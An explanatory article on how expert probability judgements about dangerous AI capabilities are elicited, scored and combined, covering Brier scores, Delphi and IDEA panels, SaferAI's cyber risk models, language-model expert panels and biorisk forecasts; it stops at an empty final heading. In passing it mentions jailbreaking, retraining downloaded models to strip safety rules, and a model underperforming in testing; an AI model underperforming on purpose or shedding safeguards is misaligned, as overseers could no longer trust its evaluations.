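# How expert judgements about dangerous AI capabilities are elicited, reported and weighed

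## What a probability judgement says and how it can be checked

Expert judgements about dangerous AI capabilities are estimates of how likely an AI system is to help cause serious harm, used to decide whether to release, restrict or regulate it. Developers rely on them when assessing a new model, governments when writing rules, and courts when a dispute depends on how dangerous a technology is. Usually nobody can measure the harm before it happens, so the decision depends on the opinions of people who are themselves unsure. Elicitation is any procedure for getting these people to express their uncertainty in numbers, usually as a probability or a range of probabilities. Some procedures are elaborate, such as the Delphi method, in which panellists revise anonymous estimates over several rounds.

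Suppose a company has trained a new language model and wants to know whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company's decision depends on this ultimate question, but no acceptable experiment can answer it, because novices would have to try to make weapons. So the company asks narrower questions: whether the model answers virology questions as well as a virologist, and whether beginners get further in a laboratory with the model than without it.

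Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory question in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people with the models completed the core of the workflow (5.2%), against five without (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models don't help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers afterwards pooled the evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74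 (the models make success less likely) to 2.62.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but it leaves the company's question open. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, so a real project would be harder. On the other hand, they had four hours of training in using the models, and the company's model is newer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A trial also measures how the average recruit does, while the worry is about an unusually able or persistent one. And on written biology benchmarks, leading models were already scoring higher than experts. There is no formula for weighing the benchmarks against the trial, so someone has to guess how far each carries over to a different model and a different user.

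### Degrees of belief

Suppose an expert looks at all this and puts the chance that the model would enable an attack at 5%. That number can't be a frequency, because there is no long run of releases of this model in which 5% ended in an attack. Some theorists have concluded that such numbers mean nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* cites the mathematician Richard von Mises, who held that a single person's "probability of death" has no meaning.

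The usual solution is to read the 5% as a subjective probability, meaning the expert's degree of belief. On the classic definition, your degree of belief in an event is 5% if you would be equally happy to buy or sell, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar when the event happens. One known problem is that a person may be willing to buy at 3 cents but sell only at 8, in which case a range describes the belief better. Another is that the payout from a bet on a catastrophe may be worthless to the winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who, during the solar eclipse of 1999, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. For this reason, some philosophers ask only what price the person considers fair, whether or not anyone bets.

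An expert's degrees of belief are subjective, but they have to be consistent with one another. An expert who gives 5% to an AI-assisted attack by 2030 and 3% to one by 2035 has made a mistake, whatever the evidence, since any attack by 2030 is also an attack by 2035. But a person can be consistent and still believe absurd things, so the numbers also have to be checked against what happens. The standard proposal is to check calibration, which means that of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Calibration is also a large part of the reason to adopt an expert's number. If the local forecaster says 10% for rain, and it has rained on about a tenth of the days when she said so before, it is sensible for her listeners to believe 10% too.

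### Scoring a forecaster

The most common way of scoring probability forecasts comes from the weather service. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were saying whatever would score well instead of what they thought, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so. The Brier score, in the form now common, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

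Take ten events of which seven happen. A forecaster who says 90% every time has a gap of 0.1 on the seven and 0.9 on the three:

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = (0.07 + 2.43) / 10 = 0.25

One who says 70% every time does better:

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21

Saying 50% every time would also score 0.25, so the overconfident forecaster has done no better than someone who shrugs. (Brier's own formula also counts the squared gap for the event's not happening, which doubles every figure. Older papers therefore report numbers that look twice as bad.)

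A forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes p and states q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is a penalty for stating something other than what she believes, and it is zero only when q equals p. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.9, the penalty is 0.04, which is the difference between the scores of the two forecasters above.

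Calibration alone is not enough for a good score. The forecaster who says 70% ten times is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one event from another. Someone who said 100% for the seven events that happened and 0% for the three that didn't would be equally well calibrated and would score 0, the best possible score. In Brier's sample of ten real rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, while stating the sample's actual frequency of rain every day would have scored 0.42, because the forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones.

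Checking probability judgements against outcomes takes many forecasts, and there are few for catastrophes. Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI-assisted attack next year at 0.1%, 5% and 30%, and no attack comes. Their squared-error scores, where lower is better, are 0.000001, 0.0025 and 0.09. The 0.1% forecast scores best, but this doesn't show whether the expert judged well or was lucky, and a forecast of zero would have scored even better. All three experts considered a year without an attack the most likely outcome.

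Even when two probability estimates differ a thousandfold, repeating the event a few times may do little to show which is more accurate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Twenty successful launches in a row would be almost certain if the risk were 1 in 100,000, but they would also be 82% likely if it were 1 in 100.

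Only indirect checks remain. One can look for incoherence in an expert's estimates, or look at how the same expert did on questions that resolved sooner, though skill at predicting next year's test results may not carry over to predicting disasters. If an estimate also implies how often smaller accidents of the same kind should occur, *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests comparing that rate with the observed one. These checks can expose an unreliable expert, but they can't establish that an estimate of 5% was right.

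### What a verdict leaves out

People who have to act often want a yes or no answer to the ultimate question rather than a probability. To give one, somebody has to choose the probability above which the answer becomes yes, and the right threshold depends on the stakes.

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the standard rule from weather forecasting. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p, it is worth taking when the expected loss, p × L, is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a harm of $100 million. The threshold is then 10%, so the safeguard isn't worth buying at a probability of 5%, where the expected loss is $5 million, but is worth buying at 45%, where the expected loss is $45 million. An expert could truthfully call the harm "unlikely"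 in both cases, because both probabilities are below 50%. If the harm were $10 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.1% and the safeguard would be worth buying in both cases. If the safeguard would prevent only half the harm, each of these thresholds would double.

The rule assumes that someone can put a figure on the loss, which is a strong assumption for mass deaths. But even without exact figures, how probable a claim must be before we act on it depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines a batch of polio vaccine that, given test results, is very probably free of live virus. That probability might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys and too low for inoculating children. So no single yes-or-no answer to "is the vaccine safe?" would suit both uses, although the probability is the same.

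Weather forecasting offers some measurements of how much usefulness is lost when a forecast gives only a yes or no. Palmer and Richardson used rainfall over Europe in the summer of 2014 to compare a single best forecast, which either predicts heavy rain or doesn't, with a set of many forecasts whose spread supplies a probability. For users whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss, the single forecast was no more useful than knowing how often it usually rains. The probabilities were useful to a much wider range of users. Catastrophic risks resemble the cheap-precaution case whenever the possible loss is far larger than the cost of preventing it. The comparison is limited evidence because the two systems differed in more than format, but adding probabilities to the single forecast also improved its value.

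Reporting the laboratory trial only as "no significant difference" loses information in the same way. That verdict is correct for the main outcome. But Hong and colleagues' pooled model of the same experiment gives an 85.5% probability that the language models help at least a little with a typical task, which few people would guess from the verdict alone.

For extreme risks, this implies that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before we should take it seriously, a point Price makes in his title. The obvious objection is that a horrifying enough story would then justify stopping anything, however far-fetched the story. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That is fair as far as it goes, but it relies on the claimed probabilities, which were the original problem.

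### Very small probabilities

If the bar is very low, a decision may depend on whether the true figure is one in a thousand or one in a million. Stated probabilities are especially untrustworthy in that region, for a reason that Ord and colleagues set out. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The probability that matters is

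P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a safety team argues that a model can't help a novice because it fails at some necessary step, and that if this is right the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The team is 95% confident in the argument. Should it be wrong (there is a way around the step, say, or the model did worse in testing than it can do), the team would put the chance at 2%. Then

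P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.001 = 0.001095

or about 0.11%, eleven times the figure the team started with. Over nine tenths of the total comes from the possibility that the team is wrong. With a larger starting figure the correction hardly matters: had the argument implied 10% instead of 1 in 10,000, the same sums would give 9.6%.

Ord and colleagues collect evidence on how often careful work fails, which helps in judging whether a 5% chance of a bad argument is too pessimistic. One estimate is that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction. The closest parallel is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven,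 which put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about thirty steps. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, far more than the risk it claimed to bound. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a gap in the argument. Their repaired version put the risk lower still, so a flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion.

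*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when speaking about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. No human reasoning is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a middling probability, but it will usually raise one as small as one in a billion, because nearly any alternative is higher. A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the figure given as 2% in the example, the probability of disaster if the argument fails in some unspecified way. Ord and colleagues say as much about the collider. Changing that figure from 0.1% to 20% raises the total from about 0.015% to about 1%, some seventy times higher. The formula is therefore much better for showing that a tiny probability can't be taken at face value than for supplying a replacement. In practice,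 the remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the weak points of the first, since both would then have to fail before the unknown risk came into play.

### Believing, reporting and deciding

Jeffrey's vaccine example was part of his reply to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who had argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, Rudner said, so accepting one means judging the evidence strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey answered that scientists should state probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the choice to whoever has to act. Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* defends this reply, along with a related one from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that only decisions about how to act require value judgements and that a scientist,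 as such, need only decide what to believe.

On this view, the expert forms a belief and reports it, and someone else makes the decision. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) similarly separates whether a forecast matches what the forecaster thinks, whether it matches what happens, and whether it benefits the people who use it. A forecast can fail on any one of these while doing well on another.

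The wish for a particular decision can change the expert advice meant to inform it, as happened the night before the Challenger launch. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets, concluded that it was too cold to launch safely, and their managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected angrily. The managers then overruled the engineers and told NASA to go ahead. In the account that Price relays, the advice changed because of pressure from NASA, Thiokol's customer.

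Keeping value judgements out of the report is harder than Jeffrey made it sound. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* argues that advisers cannot, in practice, avoid making them because of the form in which they must communicate. An expert with a vague belief of "somewhere between 2% and 10%" may have to choose between boxes for low, medium and high, and so must decide which mistake she would rather make. An expert might also believe 5% but write 10% to be on the safe side. If the official who reads her report has already set the threshold for action at 8%, lower than the consequences alone would justify, also to be on the safe side, he will act on the 10% when he would have held back at 5%. He has no way of knowing that her figure already included a margin for safety.

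## Turning benchmark results into risk estimates with expert panels

SaferAI, an organisation that researches how to manage AI risks, has asked panels of experts to use an AI model's test scores to estimate, in numbers, the harm it could do. This work has so far focused mostly on cyberattacks, because there are many tests of hacking skill and attacks are common enough to leave some records.

### A workshop on malware

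*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study about a criminal gang that attacks a large American company. The gang tricks employees with emails, installs malicious software (malware), spreads through the company's systems and steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the gang's chance of developing and deploying the malware, assuming the emails had worked and the gang had full access to an AI model.

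The researchers invited twenty specialists from think tanks, universities, laboratories and government. Nine took part. Two of them left after an hour, and the researchers discarded the answers of two more who had misread the question, which left five people for the harder questions.

The experts estimated the gang's chance of success with help from hypothetical AI models. For each of five puzzles, they imagined a model that could reliably solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The puzzles came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles in which the solver has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes on the easiest of the five and five and a half hours on the hardest. The organisers told the experts that the gang's chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

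Putting the question this way lets developers reuse the answers for new models by finding the hardest puzzle a model solves and looking up the corresponding probability.

The estimates ranged from 30% to 35% for the models of early 2025, and from 40% to 65% for a model able to solve nearly every task in Cybench. Each expert gave a single percentage, so these ranges mostly reflect disagreement among the experts rather than how unsure each of them was.

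Much of the disagreement was between two groups, which the organisers had formed to keep the discussions small. Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than the puzzles, and that few people know how to use a model well. The question had already specified what the model could do, so the groups disagreed about how much you can infer from solved puzzles about real crime. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more such puzzles won't help, and that tests should look more like the real activity.

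In the published estimates, discussion sometimes widened the gap between the groups. On the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest team about four hours, Group A's three remaining members averaged 52% before talking and 58% afterwards, while Group B's two went from 33.5% to 33%. With so few people, the averages depend a lot on who was in which group. On the easiest puzzle, discussion seems to have worked as intended. One member of Group B started at 75%, far above everyone else, and ended at 30%.

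The experts had only fifteen minutes per puzzle. They asked how good the company's defences were, how long the gang had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or just once. Some of them answered on different assumptions. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

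The workshop used a compressed variant of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the classic procedure. Each expert reads the same briefing and independently writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator removes the names and sends round a summary of where the experts agree and disagree, including the reasoning behind outlying answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Working independently at first means the most senior person can't sway the others' first estimates, and anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds.

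Expert panels are slow and expensive. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years.

SaferAI uses a variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). First, each expert studies the evidence and makes a private estimate, so that the group doesn't influence it. The experts then compare their estimates and discuss them directly, whereas a classic Delphi panel would see only a summary. The discussion is meant to expose different readings of the question and bring out evidence that only some of the experts know. They aren't asked to agree, and each then makes a second private estimate, so anyone who remains unpersuaded doesn't have to go along with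 the rest. Finally, the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them, though different pooling rules can give different answers.

Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by the statistician Anca Hanea and others as evidence that the discussion improves accuracy. Researchers can measure such an improvement only on questions whose answers are known, so it is an assumption that discussion also makes experts' judgements about future AI models more accurate.

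The protocol also changes how each expert states an estimate. Its usual question has four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it when they estimate the extremes. Asking for the extremes first makes them consider how the true value could be surprisingly low or high. The last part deals with a related kind of overconfidence, which is that people asked for a range they are 90% sure of usually give one that is too narrow. Here they choose their own range and then say how sure they are of it.

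Suppose two experts both give a range of 20% to 50% and a best guess of 30%, but one is 60% confident that the true value lies in that range and the other is 95% confident. The analyst fits a curve to each expert's answers, and the first expert's curve extends well below 20% and well above 50%. Asking only for a best guess would have hidden this difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) relies on the protocol's published guide for the claim that this format reduces bias.

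As a partial check, they measured whether each expert on their own panel gave wider ranges where her best guess was further from the group's average, since an expert who is far from her colleagues has some reason to be less sure. The correlation ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges at all. This can't show who was right, because an outlier may know something the others don't.

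### From one step to annual damage

The malware step is a small part of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-stage procedure for getting from such a step to an estimate of harm. Analysts choose a set of attack scenarios, break each one into parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then match the parts to benchmarks, ask experts how each part would change as AI models score higher on those benchmarks, and combine the answers. In a misuse scenario, the expected damage per year is the product of the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

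The figures for the case without AI come from past incidents and other data, and a specialist reviews them. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, the researchers sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, after altering three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one reviewer was tested, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

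The team first tried the procedure with human experts on ransomware attacks against small companies. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, give ranges and reasons for all 50 estimates, and then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters. Covering one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

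As a simplified example of how the answers combine, suppose an attack has four steps, with the invented probabilities below. Each is the probability that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 40% | 50% | 40–60% |
| Install the malware | 25% | 40% | 30–50% |
| Reach the valuable files | 50% | 50% | 40–60% |
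| Collect a ransom | 30% | 30% | 20–40% |

Multiplying down the columns gives

without AI: 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015, or 1.5%

with AI: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%

so AI doubles the chance of success. But the ranges multiply too:

lowest: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0096, or about 1%

highest: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.072, or about 7%

The top of the final range is 7.5 times the bottom, although no single step has a top more than twice its bottom.

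If the errors at different steps are unrelated, all four are unlikely to be in the same direction. The usual way to account for this is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each step from the expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. If the ranges in the table are 90% intervals with independent, bell-shaped errors, about 90% of the results fall between 1.6% and 4.7%. If the errors all move together, the 90% interval is the full 1% to 7%.

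An expert's errors at different steps are probably correlated. Someone who shares Group B's view of puzzles, for example, will tend to give low figures at every step. Murray and colleagues therefore take all the values in each run from one randomly chosen expert, so that they don't combine an optimist's estimate for the first step with a pessimist's for the second.

Annual damage also depends on quantities that have no upper limit. Suppose 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, each attempt has a 3% chance of success, and a successful attack costs the victim $100,000. The expected damage is $3 million a year. If the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the cost per attack could each be half or double these figures, the expected damage could be as low as $375,000 or as high as $24 million. The ransomware panel disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than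 about probabilities, and the disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities also goes wrong when experts forget that each estimate should assume success at the earlier steps. If half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average chance of success at any step taken alone is 50%. Multiplying four of these gives about 6%. But a randomly chosen gang has a 33% chance of completing all four steps, because the gangs that get past the first step are mostly the skilled ones. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by fixing the type of attacker in each scenario. Their calculation still doesn't account for every connection, including the presumable increase in gangs that try if success becomes more likely.

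For ransomware, the human panel's distribution of total risk was so lopsided that its mean lay above the range containing the middle half of the results. This can happen when a few very high estimates pull up the mean. If eight experts expect damage of $1 million and a ninth expects $100 million, the mean is $12 million, which is far from every expert's estimate. Some individual answers were also odd. One expert put a quantity at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value, and another gave the same figure at every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for showing which defences to prioritise and where experts disagree.

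### Whether narrower questions help

An expert who answers one broad question about the annual damage from AI-assisted ransomware must consider attackers, defences and AI abilities together, and may forget one of them. Narrower questions let her consider each in turn. Benchmarks also test narrow skills, so it is easier to say what a score implies for one step of an attack than for the whole attack. Separate estimates for each step also show where two experts disagree. If the experts in the pilot study had estimated only total damage, their dispute over what puzzle results prove might have gone unnoticed.

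On the other hand, people often know the usual outcome of something without knowing what produces it. An investigator who has seen hundreds of break-ins may know roughly how often attackers get into a network. If she has to estimate each known route separately, the total will omit any route that nobody listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas make the simplifying assumption that there are no unlisted routes. They also point out that experts answering a narrow question may each imagine a different attack, so the combined figure may not describe any coherent attack.

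Small biases also compound. Someone who overestimates every probability by a tenth (55% instead of 50%) will overestimate the combined probability by 46% after four steps and by a factor of 2.6 after ten.

Murray and colleagues compromise by splitting until an expert can reasonably estimate each part, but stopping where there are data on how often a step succeeds and none on the mechanisms behind it. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell us whether splitting helped in a given case, which depends on how inaccurate the expert's direct guess would have been. In the four-step example, the final range was roughly threefold with independent errors and more than sevenfold with shared ones. Splitting made the estimate worse if the direct guess would have been accurate to within 20%, and better if it could have been wrong by a factor of ten.

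A fair test would ask one panel the whole question and another the separate steps, using attacks whose frequency is already known. SaferAI's papers don't report such a test. Until there is one, a simple safeguard would be to ask the question both ways and investigate any large gap between the estimates.

### Language models in place of experts

Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, which required thousands of estimates. They had the resources to consult human experts on only one scenario, so they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts for the other eight.

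On the ransomware scenario, where the two could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The language models simulating the experts also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI model would have less effect than a weaker one, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

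For espionage and for ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' figures implied that the AI models of the time reduced expected damage. Their reason was that the tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. However, part of the fall was an artefact of how they stated their uncertainty. For quantities, Murray and colleagues calculate the mean as (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the ends of the fitted range. Suppose the best guess for damage without AI is $2 million and the range is $1 million to $20 million, which makes the mean $4.8 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess for damage with AI but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the mean falls by more than half, to $2 million.

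Lorenz and Fritz examined whether such panels can be trusted. They gave language models every role in a Delphi study, including the facilitator's. The true probability of a future attack is unknown, so they looked for tests that any reliable estimator should pass.

In one test, researchers hid an AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked five simulated experts to predict it from the other scores and some descriptions. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the predictions were off by an average of about 4.5 to 6 percentage points across three benchmarks. Guessing the average of the remaining scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the benchmarks, the predictions on two of the three benchmarks no longer tracked the true scores, which suggests that the good results came from using relevant information. The experts'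 ranges did less well, containing the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

These are good results for predicting benchmark scores. Predicting what criminals will do with an AI model is much harder, and a list of other systems' scores is of little help.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with human ones. On the malware questions from SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This doesn't show that GPT-5.1's estimates were accurate, because estimates close to Group A's are far from Group B's, and nobody knows which group was right.

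Even close agreement with all the humans would be limited evidence of accuracy, because language models learn from what experts have written and can share their mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat agreement as supporting evidence and accept that none of their tests can give final proof. The comparison with the ransomware study isn't fully independent, since Fritz was an author of that study and the simulated experts' profiles came from it.

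A panel of simulated experts may contain less variety than it appears to. On the ransomware questions, different expert profiles on the same language model gave first-round answers 2.4 points apart, while the same profile on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the simulated experts had seen a summary of one another's views, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Five profiles on one model are therefore a poor substitute for five people, and their eventual agreement is weak evidence of how certain the answer is.

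The method's clearest advantage is that researchers can look into a strange answer and run the panel again. According to the briefing in the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was only about the size of the payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability, so the earlier disagreement had come from how the question was understood.

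They also repeated a 2019 study in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the language models' median was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. When the researchers added observations made after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by a further 11% to 28%, depending on the year and scenario. A human panel would have had to meet again to consider the new evidence, but a quick update is only an improvement if the models weigh that evidence properly.

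### Confidence in a safety case

Expert probabilities can also go into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work with one that concludes that deploying the AI model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support this conclusion. The first is that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. More specific claims and evidence support these two. The researchers propose having a Delphi panel of language models assign probabilities to the most basic claims, then combining these into a level of confidence in the conclusion.

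They tried out the combining step on a fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, because

0.993⁷ = 0.952

If they had been only 95% confident in each, the result would have been 0.95⁷, or about 70%. They also tried adding the doubts instead of multiplying the confidences. The required confidence was almost the same, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%.

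A full safety case would have many more components, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that such high confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future. It would also be hard to measure, because 95% and 99.3% differ by only 4.3 points. Answers moved by about that much when Lorenz and Fritz switched language models, though on different questions. A panel of language models makes the procedure easier to repeat, as Barrett and colleagues emphasise, but repeating it with the same model would also repeat that model's biases.

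Multiplying the confidences assumes that the components fail independently, which they may not. For example, the main threat to all seven components might be that the AI model performed below its true ability in testing. The components would then tend to hold or fail together, and seven components at 95% could give an overall confidence close to 95% instead of 70%.

When a developer has two arguments for the same claim, ignoring a flaw they share makes the case look stronger than it is. If each argument is 90% likely to be sound and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if both depend on the same benchmark, that chance could be as high as 10%.

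Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to produce credible numbers, but they think the attempt improves a safety case because it makes developers look for reasons the argument might fail. They recommend that people outside the company join this search, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

An executive given a reliable figure of 95% still wouldn't know how bad things could be in the other 5% of cases. Barrett and colleagues discuss putting the probability into the claim itself, for instance by arguing that the chance of damage above a stated sum is no more than 1%. This claim is weaker than a promise of no risk, so the developer may be able to support it with more confidence, and the executive can see how much risk she is accepting.

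## Forecasts of AI-assisted biological attacks, compared with later results

Nobody has yet measured the quantities that SaferAI's panels estimated, but researchers have been able to compare two expert forecasts about AI in biology with later results. In the first, experts underestimated AI, expecting a language model to take years longer than it did to match leading virologists on a written test. In the second, they greatly overestimated how well beginners would do in a laboratory with a model's help.

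### The 2025 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* in 2025. It recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, invited because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Each estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

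The institute then described thirteen abilities that language models might have, and asked for the probability again, assuming in turn that a test in early 2026 had shown each one. If a model could match the best team of experts on a virology test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate about as much, and the superforecasters answered similarly. For an event that kills at least 100,000 people, an increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths in a single year.

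The forecast event includes more than AI-assisted attacks. Terrorists could cause an epidemic without AI, and in a later survey the institute also counted accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused. So the 0.3% isn't an estimate of the risk from AI, though the rise to 1.5% comes closer to one.

The median expert on the panel put the risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. On these figures, the two safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. But the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes the first safeguard as including a ban on releasing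 the most capable models for anyone to download. That is a demanding assumption, and the safeguards would be much less effective without the ban, because people who can download a model can also retrain it to drop its safety rules.

AI that has enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus is surely more alarming than AI that has done well on a written test, yet the median forecast was 1.25% for the first and 1.5% for the second. With 46 experts, the difference may be noise. Even so, the medians suggest that the experts weren't distinguishing very finely between the two.

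### What a conditional forecast adds

The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, meaning a probability on the assumption that something else happens first. To see why anyone would ask for one, take two experts who both put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. The first thinks it makes no difference whether a model matches the virologists, so she says 0.3% either way. The second gives a match by early 2026 only a 10% chance, and puts the risk at 1.5% if it happens and about 0.167% if it doesn't:

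0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.167% = 0.3%

Both experts answer 0.3% to the unconditional question. But if a model then matches the virologists, the first expert should stay at 0.3% and the second should rise to 1.5%.

The same sum gives a check on consistency. An expert who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% given a match can't think a match more than 20% likely, since 0.2 × 1.5% already uses up the whole 0.3%. (The check works for one person's answers. Medians across a panel needn't add up in this way.)

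A conditional forecast is only partly easier to check than an unconditional one. Researchers can soon find out whether the condition holds and whether experts then change their estimates as they said they would. But the 1.5% estimate is no easier to check than the 0.3% one, since the evidence would favour the lower estimate by ten to one only after about 190 years without such an epidemic.

### The virology test

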